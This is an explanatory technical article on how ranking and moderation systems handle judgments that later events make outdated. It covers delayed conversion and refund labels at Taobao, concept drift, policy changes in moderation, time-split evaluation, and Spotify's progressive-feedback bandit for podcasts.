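# How AI curation systems should handle items whose value changes with later events

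## How a ranking or moderation judgment goes out of date

A curation system is software that decides which items people see and in what order, and which items carry a warning or are removed. Online shops, news sites, podcast apps, search engines and social networks depend on these systems. Most of the systems combine two kinds of model. A ranking model gives each item a score for a particular person, and the system sorts the items by score. A moderation model estimates whether an item breaks the service's rules.

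Ranking and moderation judgments are both based on what is on record at one moment, usually when the item appears or when somebody opens a page. A later event can change what the right judgment would be, for example when a buyer returns a coat, a platform withdraws a rule, or a journal retracts a paper. The old judgment stays in force until someone revises it. It often stays in the training data too, so the next version of the model learns from it.

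### What the models compute

A ranking model learns from a log of user actions. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio et al., 2026) represents each entry as (u, i, τ), where u is a user, i is an item, and τ holds details such as the time and the type of action. The model uses many such entries to learn to estimate how relevant any item is to any user. A label is the recorded answer, such as "bought", "clicked" or "four stars", that the model learns from or that evaluators score it against. Clicks, views and purchases provide many labels, but they are only indirect evidence of what a person likes. A missing click is even weaker evidence, since the person may never have come across the item.

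In X's For You feed, for example, a model predicts the probability of various reactions to a post, and the post's score is roughly a weighted sum of those probabilities. Recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time are called engagement. Engagement is a measurable proxy for the quantity that matters, and often a poor one.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, describes the usual moderation process in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023). A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, and it gives each new decision a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the service may remove the item automatically, sometimes within seconds of publication. Otherwise the item waits for a human moderator, often while users can still see it. TikTok's *Our approach to content moderation* describes much the same process, in which moderators'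 decisions are used to train the models further.

A newer design does without most of the labelled examples. Engineers put the written policy into the prompt of a large language model and ask it for a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) examines this approach from inside Spotify.

In all these designs, the judgment has the form s = f(xₜ, θ), where xₜ is what the system has on record at time t, including any policy text, and θ is the model's parameters, trained on data from before t. The judgment therefore does not depend on anything that happens after t.

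### Four ways to go stale

- The outcome arrives late: a shop records a coat as sold, and the buyer returns it three weeks later.
- The world changes: a guide to storm shutters interests almost nobody in March and half the coast in September.
- The rule changes: a platform takes down a post under a rule that it drops the following year.
- Someone corrects the record: a search engine ranks a medical study highly, and the journal then retracts it.

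A return or a retraction shows that the system's answer was already incomplete or false at the time. With the storm guide and the dropped rule, the old answer may have been good when the system gave it, but the right answer has since changed. Real cases can combine these problems, as when a platform changes a rule because the facts behind it changed.

Engineers use the term "delayed feedback" for outcomes that arrive after the model has had to act or learn. A common remedy is an observation window, a fixed wait before the system provisionally records a label. With a three-day window, the system would label the coat "sold". Waiting sixty days would catch the return, but the model would then learn about this season's coats only after the season had ended.

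### Drift in the items and drift in the right judgment

Drift is change over time that makes a trained model less accurate, and it takes two forms. Let X be an item's features and Y its correct label. In what the literature calls virtual drift, P(X) changes, so the mix of items shifts but each item still deserves the same judgment as before. Despite its name, virtual drift can do real damage. In real drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same item now deserves a different judgment.

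Gama et al. (2013) illustrate real drift with a reader of online news whose interests change while the stream of articles stays much the same. If instead the reader's interests hold steady and an election fills the site with politics, the drift is in the items. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, add that both kinds of drift can happen together and that the pace varies. Drift can be sudden, as when a new market regulation takes effect, or gradual, as when tastes change slowly. It can also be recurrent, as when holiday shopping patterns return each winter.

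A policy change is the clearest case of the right judgment changing over time. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote), in a category of content that sets men and women against each other. The posts have risk labels from before and after a policy change, and the labels differ for 10,000 of them even though the posts had not changed.

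Whether retraining is worth the money depends on whether the link between inputs and labels has changed or only the inputs have. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared retraining a model with leaving it alone on artificial data streams of 20,000 examples, each with a change halfway through. Where the link had changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862 on one family of streams and from 0.867 to 0.917 on another. Where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 fresh labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. A stream with a single clean change is easier to handle than a social network, so the sizes of these gains will not carry over, but retraining probably still helps more when the link has changed.

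A change in the right judgment is also harder to detect than a change in the items. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that detecting the first typically requires labelled data, while the second shows up without any labels. Oda measured the effect of late labels. The monitor detected a change in the right judgment after 1,300 examples when labels were prompt, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 examples late. Late labels did not slow the detection of changes in the inputs. Besides spoiling individual labels, delayed feedback therefore postpones the discovery that the right judgments have changed.

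However, drift is a change in a whole stream of items, so one retracted paper among millions of documents will not noticeably move any average a monitor could track. Single corrections have to reach the system through a retraction notice, a refund record or a complaint about that item.

Early work on time in recommendation mostly studied how users change. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used more than 100 million dated Netflix ratings to model drifting tastes, and found that giving old ratings less weight made predictions worse. Koren let a film's average rating vary over time but kept the film's characteristics fixed, reasoning that items, unlike humans, "are static in their nature".

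### What a system can do about an old judgment

The response that takes the least work is to rescore the item by running the same model again on fresh inputs. A similar method, re-ranking, reorders a list the system has already scored, using new information or a second model. Both methods help only if the inputs include the later event. A model with no field for "retracted" will give a retracted paper the same score as before.

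Staff can also correct the recorded labels and retrain the model so that it stops repeating the error on new items. Earlier decisions stay as they were unless someone also runs the new model over the old items.

Re-review means judging an item again after the system has already allowed, removed or labelled it. An appeal is the familiar trigger, but audience size can also be one. TikTok's automated systems may send videos with a high number of views back to human moderators, even without new evidence about the videos.

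If re-review overturns a removal, the service can restore the item. Ofcom notes that services sometimes do this without an appeal, for instance after a fault has caused too many removals. Notification is the only remedy for people who missed a post during the weeks it was down, or who read a false post before it was taken down. Some services tell users who reported a post what happened to the report. Notifying everyone who saw the post takes more work, because the system needs a record of who they were.

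A new rule or label can be forward-only, applying just to new items, or retroactive, applying also to items already judged. Platforms have a practical reason to prefer forward-only changes, because relabelling old data after a revision of the guidelines is often impractical, as Palla and colleagues observe. The training set then contains labels made under two versions of the guidelines, and a model fitted to all of it learns a blend that matches neither version.

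Lu and colleagues built a system that avoids the retraining by keeping a library of 40,000 labeled past cases. For a new post, it retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each counts as one vote for its current label if its similarity to the post passes a threshold set for that case. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human. When the policy changes, staff relabel cases in the library and leave the models unchanged. In the system's best categories, about 87 percent of the posts it assigned to a category belonged there, and it caught about 90 percent of the posts that belonged. A policy written in a prompt is even quicker to edit, but Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can be enough to change a model's output.

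Both methods make it easy to change future judgments, but they don't revise past ones on their own. A post removed last year stays down until the platform decides to judge it again.

### Two standards for a past judgment

A reviewer can assess whether an old judgment was right using only the information available when it was made, or using everything known now.

Suppose a post says on Monday that a town's tap water is unsafe. The water company, which was right in 98 of the last 100 such scares, denies it, and a moderator removes the post as false. On Thursday an independent laboratory finds contamination. The removal now looks like a harmful mistake, but it was reasonable on Monday, given the company's record and the lack of any evidence that this case was an exception.

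The verdicts differ because one is about how well the moderator used the evidence available then, and the other is about whether the decision was right given what is known now. Good use of incomplete evidence still produces some wrong decisions. So the post should go back up on Thursday whether or not anyone was at fault, but a single bad outcome is a weak reason to rewrite the moderation policy. The available evidence includes anything the moderator could have known at the time. If the moderator could have known on Monday that the laboratory would report on Thursday, a temporary warning might have been better than removal.

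Training a model should draw on both standards. The label should be the best answer known now ("returned", for the coat), because that is what the model should predict. The inputs should be kept as they were at the time of the decision, because the model won't have later information when it makes new decisions.

### Testing without the future

Evaluation needs the same care. A time-split test trains a model on events up to and including a chosen date and tests it only on later ones. A random split holds back a random share of the events for testing, such as one in five, regardless of date.

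Randomly splitting data into training and test sets lets a model learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on. For example, a video might draw little notice until a celebrity shares it on June 10. A random split puts many of the views after June 10 into training and some of the views from early June into the test. The model learns that the video is popular and correctly "predicts" that a certain person watched it on June 5, when nobody could have foreseen its success. *Modeling Online Behavior in Recommender Systems* (Filipovic, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2021) says that this kind of testing leads to "false confidence".

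One compromise, leave-one-out, holds back each person's last action and trains on the rest. It keeps each history in order but lets the histories overlap in time, so if Ann's last click was in March, the model may still train on what everyone else clicked until December. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for inspecting such splits, found leakage in 89 percent of the test targets in a leave-one-out split of the shopping dataset Diginetica. The method is still the norm in research on predicting a person's next action. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found it in 77.3 percent of 75 recent conference papers, compared with 16 percent that used a common cutoff date. The choice of split can change which model comes out best. Across recommendation research more widely, Mancino and colleagues found random splits of some kind in 57 percent of 1,497 pairings of a paper with a dataset.

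A cutoff also has to cover everything computed from the log. Popularity counts are a common leak, since a total for the whole year includes December activity that a prediction made in March shouldn't use. *Ocean4Rec* (2026), a study of video recommendation, shows how to apply a cutoff consistently. The models used viewing data up to March 31, 2026, and the test used events from April 1 to 27. The researchers also calculated the age of each title as of March 31.

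Such tests usually leave fewer people to test on and more items with little or no history. A cutoff date for events also does not determine when to read the labels. If engineers export the April log on April 30, a coat bought on April 29 counts as sold, even though the buyer may return it by the middle of May.

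## Purchases that are later refunded: training on labels that change

Refunds are a routine problem for Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping app. Shopping apps often decide which items to show by estimating the conversion rate, the probability that somebody who clicks on an item will buy it. Right after a click, the log contains no purchase, so the label is "not bought". If the user buys the item an hour later, the label changes to "bought". If the user then gets a refund, the click counts as a failure.

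Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, use Taobao records to predict the net conversion rate instead. This is the probability that a person who clicks on an item will buy it and not get a refund:

net conversion rate = purchase rate × (1 − refund rate)

In the Taobao data, items with higher purchase rates generally had lower refund rates (the share of purchases that end in a refund). But the refund rate rose again among items with purchase rates above 80 percent, which a ranking by purchases alone would place highest.

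### One thousand clicks

Suppose 1,000 people click on an item, and the system uses a 15-minute observation window after each click. Sixty people buy within their windows, another 40 buy later, and 30 of the 100 buyers eventually get a refund. When the windows close, the observed purchase rate is 6 percent. The eventual purchase rate is 10 percent, or 7 percent after refunds.

The early figure is close to the net rate only by luck, because two errors partly cancel in this example. Fresh labels miss late purchases, which makes the figure too low, and late refunds, which makes it too high. If 60 buyers had got refunds, the early figure would still be 6 percent, but the net rate would be 4 percent.

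### Stale labels or false ones

Waiting until every label is final would make the model stale. Gao and Yang (2022), in *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling*, found that 58.7 percent of the conversions in a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo came within a day. The rest arrived over a long period, and the labels took 30 days to become final.

Even a one-day wait for labels is long on Taobao, because purchase rates change from hour to hour and drop sharply after midnight. Luo and colleagues compared a model that waited for complete labels and updated once a day with one that learned continuously from incomplete labels and corrected them as new information arrived. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, for which random guessing scores 0.5. The model that waited scored 0.7476 and the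 continuous one 0.7525.

The same holds for predicting how much people will spend. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that immediate purchases made up only about 40 percent of the final sales value in its Taobao data. Even so, a model that learned from each purchase as it came in scored 0.8165, against 0.8055 for one that waited seven days for the full amount. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019), which studied clicks on video ads at Twitter, reports that delaying model updates by as little as five minutes could do serious damage.

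A system that doesn't wait records every future buyer as a non-buyer. These false negatives lower the estimated purchase rate, and a short window lowers it most for expensive products, because people take longer to decide on them. Clicks also jump when a promotion begins, but most of the purchases come later, so the model learns from many false negatives when the shop is busiest.

### Modelling the delay

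An early solution, from *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014), was to train two models together to predict both the purchase and its delay. One estimates p(x), the probability that a click with features x will eventually lead to a purchase. The other estimates how long the buyer will take, using an exponential distribution with rate λ(x), so the average delay is 1/λ(x).

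If a purchase has arrived after a delay d, the model learns from both the purchase and the delay. If no purchase has arrived after an elapsed time e, there are two possible explanations. Either the person will never buy, which has probability 1 − p(x), or the person will buy but hasn't yet, which has probability p(x) · exp(−λ(x)e). The model therefore assigns the silence a total probability of

1 − p(x) + p(x) · exp(−λ(x)e)

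For example, if a click has a 10 percent chance of leading to a purchase and the average delay is one day, then after an hour without a purchase, the chance that one is still to come is 9.6 percent. The hour is therefore very weak evidence that the click failed. After five days without a purchase, the chance is below 0.1 percent, and the model can safely treat the click as a failure.

But real delays need not be exponential, and *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) got better predictions on real data by dropping that assumption. Chapelle's model is also slow to fit. With roughly 100 input variables, Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, needed about 2,546 seconds to fit it, compared with 121 seconds for a simpler correction of their own. The model also assumes, as they note, that a converted click can never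 become unconverted, an assumption that refunds break.

The evidence on how well the model works on a continuous stream of data is mixed. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that it did worse than no correction on Criteo data, with an AUC of 0.8132 against 0.8376. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), also using Criteo data, found that it did slightly better, with 0.8366 against 0.8353. The results probably depend a good deal on how a team builds the stream and the uncorrected baseline, so an older method's rank in any one comparison deserves some caution.

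### Entering a record again

A more direct system, built by Ktena and colleagues at Twitter, labels every ad "not clicked" the moment it appears and enters the record again as a positive if a click arrives. It can accept a correction after any delay and doesn't have to store unlabelled records while it waits.

However, the second record doesn't erase the first. If the system in the Taobao example immediately labelled all 1,000 clicks as negative and later added a positive record for each of the 100 buyers, it would have 100 positives in 1,100 records, or 9.1 percent. One fix is to let the model learn this distorted rate, b, and then convert it with the formula b / (1 − b), which gives the original 10 percent.

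The alternative is importance weighting, which gives some records more weight than others in training so that the weighted data have the same mix as the true data. In a one-week live test on Twitter, the weighted version brought in 55 percent more revenue per thousand ad requests than uncorrected training. The test ignored advertisers' budgets, so the gain may differ in normal operation.

A short observation window prevents some false negatives. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, use importance weights to correct for conversions still missing when the training data are collected. But their method never re-enters late buyers, so the buyers' false labels stay in the data. Yang and colleagues combined a short window, re-entry after it closes, and importance weights. Their method reached an AUC of 0.8402 on Criteo,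 compared with 0.8450 for a model given the final labels.

Yang and colleagues also tested it live on Taobao, where sales value was 1.8 percent higher than with the best earlier method. They calculated sales value as the number of items sold times their price, without subtracting refunds.

### How the weights work

Luo and colleagues use the same weights and add a matching set for refunds. For purchases, let

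- x be the features of a click, such as the item's category and the time of day;
- y be the final purchase label, 1 if the person buys and 0 otherwise;
- pᵥ(x) be the probability of an eventual purchase;
- hᵥ be the delay between the click and the purchase;
- Wᵥ be the length of the observation window;
- dᵥ(x) = pᵥ(x) · P(hᵥ > Wᵥ | y = 1, x), the probability that the click leads to a purchase after the window has closed.

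The weight for a record labelled "bought" is

wᵥ⁺(x) = 1 + dᵥ(x)

and the weight for a record labelled "not bought" is

wᵥ⁻(x) = [1 − pᵥ(x)] · [1 + dᵥ(x)] / [1 − pᵥ(x) + dᵥ(x)]

Each weight is the true probability of a label divided by its probability in the training data. In the example, the system enters the 1,000 clicks when their windows close and then re-enters the 40 late purchases. The training data now have 1,040 records, and 100 of them are positive. The other 940 are the 900 clicks that never led to a purchase and the 40 false negatives. The purchase rate in these records is 9.6 percent, which is much better than 6 percent but still too low.

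Here pᵥ is 0.10, and 40 percent of purchases are late, so dᵥ is 0.04. The positive weight is 1.04. The negative weight is 0.90 × 1.04 / 0.94, or about 0.996. After weighting, the 100 positives count as 104 and the 940 negatives as 936, so the rate is 104 out of 1,040, or exactly 10 percent.

With no observation window, every purchase is late, so dᵥ equals pᵥ and the formulas reduce to the weights that Ktena and colleagues used at Twitter.

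For refunds, z is the refund label, pᵣ(x) is the probability that a purchase is refunded, hᵣ is the delay between purchase and refund, and Wᵣ is a separate observation window that opens at the purchase. The formulas are the same, with dᵣ(x) = pᵣ(x) · P(hᵣ > Wᵣ | z = 1, y = 1, x). Suppose 20 of the 30 refunds arrive within this window and 10 arrive later. Without a correction, the refund rate would appear to be 20 percent, and even a perfect purchase model would give a net rate of 8 percent. Re-entering the 10 late refunds gives 30 positives in 110 records. The weights are then 1.1 for a refund and 0.9625 for a record labeled as kept, which restores the refund rate to 30 percent and the net rate to 7 percent.

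A real system has to estimate all of these probabilities. Luo and colleagues take pᵥ from the model they are training, and the share of late purchases from a second model trained on old logs. If the second model estimated the late share at 20 percent instead of 40, the corrected purchase rate in the example would be 9.8 percent. The error is small here because few clicks lead to purchases. Yang and colleagues point out that a bad estimate may cause more bias where the conversion rate is high.

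The best window is short. On Criteo, Yang and colleagues got the best results with about 15 minutes, when only about 35 percent of conversions had arrived, and windows longer than an hour clearly hurt performance. On Taobao, Luo and colleagues got the best results with a purchase window of about 70 minutes. For refunds, windows longer than 15 minutes lowered the AUC, and the longest could be worse than no window. So once the weights correct for the missing labels, fresh data are more useful than complete data.

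### Separate predictions for purchases and refunds

Researchers in this area were late to account for refunds, partly because the public datasets from Criteo and Tencent record clicks and purchases but not refunds. *Entire Space Cascade Delayed Feedback Modeling for Effective Conversion Rate Prediction* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that accounts for refunds but updates only about once a day.

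Luo and colleagues therefore released CASCADE, a dataset of 41 million ad clicks on Taobao over 25 days, with the times of 3.7 million purchases and 2.0 million refunds. The researchers deliberately included extra users who often ask for refunds, so the dataset's refund rate of more than half can't be taken as Taobao's real rate.

The first test compared predicting the net rate directly with predicting purchases and refunds separately and combining the two. Both versions used simple re-entry. Separate prediction had an AUC of 0.7525, and direct prediction had 0.7514. The two differed much more in calibration, which is how closely the average prediction matches the actual rate. The direct model's predictions were 24 percent too high on average, and the combined predictions were 4 percent too high. The difference in calibration probably matters more in advertising, where the predicted probability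 helps to set the bid.

Luo and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the labels. The direct model's labels count both a person who never bought and a person who bought and got a refund as failures. But the second person behaved like a buyer until the refund, and the model relies too heavily on signs of an intention to buy.

The full method, TESLA, uses separate predictions, a 15-minute window for each stage, and the weights above. The purchase and refund networks share some layers and keep others private. TESLA also trains on pairs of records, learning to score a buyer above a non-buyer. Fast purchases get more weight in these pairs because users with high purchase rates tended to buy faster. For the non-buyers, TESLA favors clicks with a low predicted purchase rate because they are less likely to lead to a purchase later.

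Each updating method worked through the data in time order, training on one 15-minute segment and making predictions for the clicks in the next. The main score was relative AUC, where zero means no better than the starting model, which never updates, and 100 percent means as good as an "oracle" that trains on the final labels. TESLA scored 81.03 percent, and the strongest earlier method, DEFER, scored 68.62 percent. On a similar measure that gives more weight to finding the rare successes, TESLA scored 78.61 percent and DEFER scored 63.68 percent.

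Those gains are small in absolute terms, because the starting model and the oracle differ by only 0.029 in AUC. TESLA's raw AUC was 0.7588 and DEFER's was 0.7552. Small differences in AUC can still be worth money at Taobao's scale.

Correcting the refund labels accounts for little of the improvement. With separate purchase and refund networks and no paired training, TESLA scored 0.7555, about the same as DEFER. In that version, the refund window and refund weights together added only 0.0009. Sharing some layers between the two networks raised the score to 0.7579, probably because refunds are scarce and the refund network could use what the purchase network had learned. Paired training added the rest of the improvement.

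The "final" labels in this test also have an early cutoff. The test counted purchases only within three days of the click, and refunds only within three days of the purchase. A coat returned after three weeks therefore counts as a success even for the oracle. Luo and colleagues repeated the test with refund limits of five and seven days, and TESLA still outperformed the method of Yang and colleagues, but both limits are too short to include the coat's return.

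### Learning from late purchases without re-entering old clicks

Re-entry keeps the purchase model learning from old clicks, although traffic may have changed since. TWICE, which researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou published in July 2026, handles clicks and later purchases on separate schedules, which the researchers call clocks. On the click clock, each click enters the training data once, after a short window, with whatever label it has by then. On the conversion clock, purchases continue to arrive for 30 days, but they update only a model of the delay between click and purchase.

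The link between the two is that

early purchase rate = 30-day purchase rate × share of buyers who buy early

In the example above, the early rate is 6 percent and 60 percent of buyers buy early, so the eventual rate is 10 percent. TWICE trains its 30-day prediction so that the prediction multiplied by the early share matches the early labels.

The early share is hard to learn because the purchases that arrive on any one day come from clicks on many different days. Suppose an ordinary day's clicks produce 100 purchases, 60 on the same day and 40 two days later. A sale triples Monday's traffic. On Wednesday the shop receives 60 purchases from Wednesday's clicks and 120 from Monday's. Anyone who looked only at Wednesday's purchases would conclude that two thirds of buyers wait two days, when the true share is still 40 percent.

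TWICE corrects for this by dividing the arrivals by the number of purchases it had expected from each day's clicks. This gives the correct shares: 60 out of 100, or 60 percent, for Wednesday and 120 out of 300, or 40 percent, for Monday.

On Criteo data, TWICE closed 81.8 percent of the AUC gap between an uncorrected model and an oracle, compared with 57.2 percent for the best earlier method. These percentages aren't comparable with TESLA's, because TESLA's baseline is a model that never updates. Kuaishou ran an eight-day live test on 10 percent of the traffic in its Kwai advertising system and waited for the 30-day windows to close before counting the results. Revenue rose by 1.858 percent and conversions by 2.061 percent compared with the existing model, and the company then adopted TWICE for all traffic. The live result is stronger evidence than the offline scores, but it concerns conversions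 only, and TWICE has no step for purchases that buyers later undo.

### Waiting only for the labels that need it

Maturity masking avoids most false negatives without any weights. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, November 2026) divides the period in which a purchase can happen into four consecutive time buckets. A separate model output for each bucket estimates the probability of a purchase in that bucket, given that none came earlier. A "no purchase" label counts in training only once its bucket has ended. The model can therefore learn about the first day from a two-day-old record, while that record's label for the following week stays masked.

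The bucket estimates combine into one purchase probability. With two buckets and the numbers from the example, 60 of 1,000 people buy in the first bucket and 40 of the remaining 940 in the second:

1 − (1 − 60/1,000) × (1 − 40/940) = 10 percent

The researchers measured how much each model reduced prediction error, compared with always guessing the average rate, on Criteo data covering 12 days after each ad appeared. Their masking method reduced it by 36.70 percent, compared with 28.88 percent for an ordinary network trained only on final labels and 36.36 percent for Yasui and Fujita's importance weighting. The difference between masking and weighting is smaller than the usual variation from one test period to the next, so the two are about equal on this evidence. The masking method also learned to predict ad clicks as an extra task, and without that task it reduced the error by 36.28 percent.

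The ordinary network did badly because it was trained only on final labels. A purchase is final as soon as it happens, but a non-purchase becomes final only after 12 days. The training data therefore included recent buyers and left out recent non-buyers, and the network's average prediction was off by 3.4 percentage points from the true rate of about 5 percent. With masking, it was off by 0.26 points. When the researchers applied one constant correction to all of the ordinary network's predictions, its score rose to 36.69, nearly the same as the full method's, so most of the full method's advantage came from getting the overall rate right. The correction relied on a day of complete labels that a live system wouldn't have had yet.

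### What these methods need

All of these methods require engineers to know in advance what kind of later event to look for. TESLA can handle refunds because it has a refund label, a refund window and a model of refund delays. It has no equivalents for recalls, so if a safety agency recalls a heater six months after the sale, the purchase stays labeled a success.

The methods also need a usable history of delays. TWICE assumes that delays stay stable within each group of similar clicks and that its earlier predictions were right on average. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some bias always remains, because their weights come from past data. If a shop extends its return period from 7 to 60 days, refund delays change suddenly, and its old logs contain no examples of refunds in the second month. Masking copes better with a change in timing, since it doesn't extrapolate from past delays to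 fill in missing labels. But engineers still use past delays to choose where its last bucket ends.

Finally, the outcome has to reach the log soon enough to be useful for training. If it takes months, a system may have to predict it from early signals, as Spotify does for podcasts. Some outcomes never reach the log. A buyer who hates the coat but misses the return deadline leaves the same record as one who wears it every day, so changing the weight or window can't separate the two.

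## Podcasts at Spotify: estimating two-month value from the first days

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later. It measures success in active days, the number of days a person listens to a show during the 60 days starting when they first try it. A show released last week has no 60-day counts yet.

Spotify counts active days because the shows people try are often not the ones they stay with. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe an earlier Spotify system that scores a new recommendation as

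score = chance that the person tries the show × expected active days if they do

Suppose 10 percent of the people who see a comedy podcast try it, and they listen on 2 days on average, while 6 percent try a history podcast and listen on 5 days. Multiplying each podcast's two figures gives the comedy a score of 0.2 and the history podcast 0.3, so the history podcast ranks higher even though fewer people try it. In one A/B test, a live experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a system, ranking podcasts this way raised listening from recommendations by 81 percent over 60 days for the users it affected.

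However, the system learned the expected active days only from people who had tried a show at least 60 days earlier. It gave all newer shows the same default value, so it could distinguish between new releases only by the chance of a first listen.

### Learning while recommending

Choosing among new shows is a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives information only about that machine. The gambler has to divide the pulls between machines that have paid well so far and machines that might pay better. For Spotify, the machines are shows, and it takes 60 days to see the full result of each pull.

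McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, proposed an algorithm that starts learning from a reward before all of it has arrived. After a person tries a show, the log has a 1 for each day they listen and a 0 for each day they don't. An active day stays in the total whatever happens later, unlike a purchase, which a refund can turn from a success into a failure.

The researchers had 8.77 million such records for 400 shows. The middle half of the shows averaged between 2.6 and 4.6 active days after the day of the first listen. Shows in the same category differed from each other far more than the categories did, so knowing that a new show was about true crime did little to help predict its average. Early listening predicted it much better. With enough listeners, the first eight days would explain half of the variance between shows, and the first month would explain 95 percent.

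### How the impatient bandit updates its estimate

The algorithm starts from a prior, which describes what to expect from a new show before anyone has tried it. Engineers fit the prior to older shows with complete records. For each show, they calculate a listening curve, the share of its listeners who came back on each day. The prior consists of the average curve, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ, which shows how the days vary together across shows. For example, Σ shows whether shows with an unusually good day 5 also tended to have a good day 40. Another matrix, V, shows how much individual listeners vary around their show's curve.

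A Bayesian filter then revises the curve for each new show as entries arrive. Suppose the log has the first ℓ days of one person's record, z. The revised curve is

μ′ = μ + C(Σₗ + Vₗ)⁻¹(z − μₗ)

Here μₗ, Σₗ and Vₗ are the parts of μ, Σ and V that cover those ℓ days, and C holds the covariances between every day of the curve and the observed days. The last factor is the difference between the person's observed activity and the prior mean. C extends the correction to days that haven't happened yet, and a larger V makes it smaller. The estimate of a show's active days is the sum of its curve.

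For a single-number example, suppose the prior mean for a new show is 10 active days and the estimate from early records is 16, each with a standard deviation of 4. The filter weights each figure by one over its variance. Both weights are 1/16, so the new mean is halfway between the two, at 13. The new variance is 1 / (1/16 + 1/16) = 8, a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the early estimate came from fewer listeners and had a standard deviation of 8, its weight would be only 1/64 and the new mean would be 11.2.

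The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number from each show's current distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. Each show's chance of selection therefore equals the current probability that it is the best. Suppose the only candidates are the show above, now at 13 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and a fresh release still at 10 with a standard deviation of 4. The fresh release gets the higher draw about 27 percent of the time. A rule that always chose the higher mean would never recommend the fresh release, so it would collect no data that could reveal whether its true value was 18. As records accumulate, the distributions narrow and the recommendations concentrate on the better shows.

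### What the early days are worth

In this field, regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best option. If the best available show would bring 6 active days per person and the recommended shows bring 4, the regret is 2 days per person. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, a longer paper with the same main title, proved an upper limit on the expected regret for a slightly modified version of the algorithm:

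expected regret on day t ≤ exp(−VoPF(t)) × D(t) + a small rounding error

D(t) is the limit for an algorithm that ignores partial records and waits for the full 60 days. VoPF is the value of progressive feedback, which measures how much the partial records reduce uncertainty about a show's true average, beyond what the complete records already reveal. When the distributions are normal, as the proof assumes,

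VoPF = ½ ln(variance without the partial records / variance with them)

The definition assumes that every earlier user had tried the show, so VoPF depends on how people listen and not on what the algorithm recommended. If that were true in the example above, the variance would fall from 16 to 8, VoPF would be 0.35, and the limit on regret would be 29 percent lower. If early listening were unrelated to later listening, VoPF would be zero and using the early data would not help.

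There are no complete records during the first 60 days, so D(t) stays at its starting value however many people use the app. Until then, only the partial records can lower the limit. The formula gives only an upper limit, but in simulations with artificial data, the algorithm's actual advantage over waiting closely followed VoPF.

### Four versions on the same records

McDonald and colleagues tested the algorithm by replaying real listening records. They fitted the prior to 200 shows released from September to December 2021. The algorithm then chose among 200 shows released from January to March 2022, across 180 simulated days. They tested four versions, which all used Thompson sampling and differed only in the feedback they received.

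| Version | Feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | The complete record, after 60 days | Poor for the first 60 days |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the person came back the next day | Level with the progressive version for about a month, then stopped improving |
| Progressive | Each day's entry as it arrived | Close to the oracle |
| Oracle | The complete record at once, which is impossible in practice | Lowest regret |

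The day-two version quickly settled on a small group of shows that weren't the best. More data didn't help, because the proxy ranked the shows in the wrong order.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to a real catalog, with 60 shows, one of which was replaced each day. Each show stayed for only about 60 days, so the delayed version got its first complete record of a show about when the show left. The delayed version did no better than the day-two proxy, and the progressive version had less than half the regret of either.

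Much of the progressive version's advantage comes from the fitted prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative one, the progressive version did about as badly as the delayed one. The uninformative prior had no links between days, so a good first week didn't raise the forecast for the second month.

### The live test

The simulations replayed the records of people who had already chosen to try a show. Zhang and colleagues report a two-month A/B test at Spotify that involved hundreds of millions of users. The test changed the order of shows on the home page's "Shows you might like" shelf, which has up to 20 podcasts that the person has never played. The control group got Maystre and colleagues' system, with its 60-day wait. The treatment group got the same scoring formula but with the filter's estimate of active days.

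For recently released shows, recommendations appeared on screens about equally often in both groups (2 percent more often with the filter). With the filter, first listens per appearance were nearly 30 percent higher, and active days and minutes per appearance were each more than 50 percent higher. These figures imply that each first listen also led to at least 15 percent more active days. Months later, the researchers found that the filter had moved recommendations away from the half of new shows that held listeners least well and toward those that held them best.

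Across all shows on the shelf, active days per appearance rose by 7 percent and minutes by more than 10 percent, while first listens fell slightly. A team that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the change. Spotify later extended the method to more of the app and then to all users.

The test is strong evidence for the filter but not for Thompson sampling, because the live version ranked shows by their mean estimates and did no deliberate exploration. Spotify's product teams hadn't made exploration a priority. The system could still learn about new shows, since people also find podcasts by searching and through other parts of the app. But if nobody found a show in those ways, its estimate would stay at the prior.

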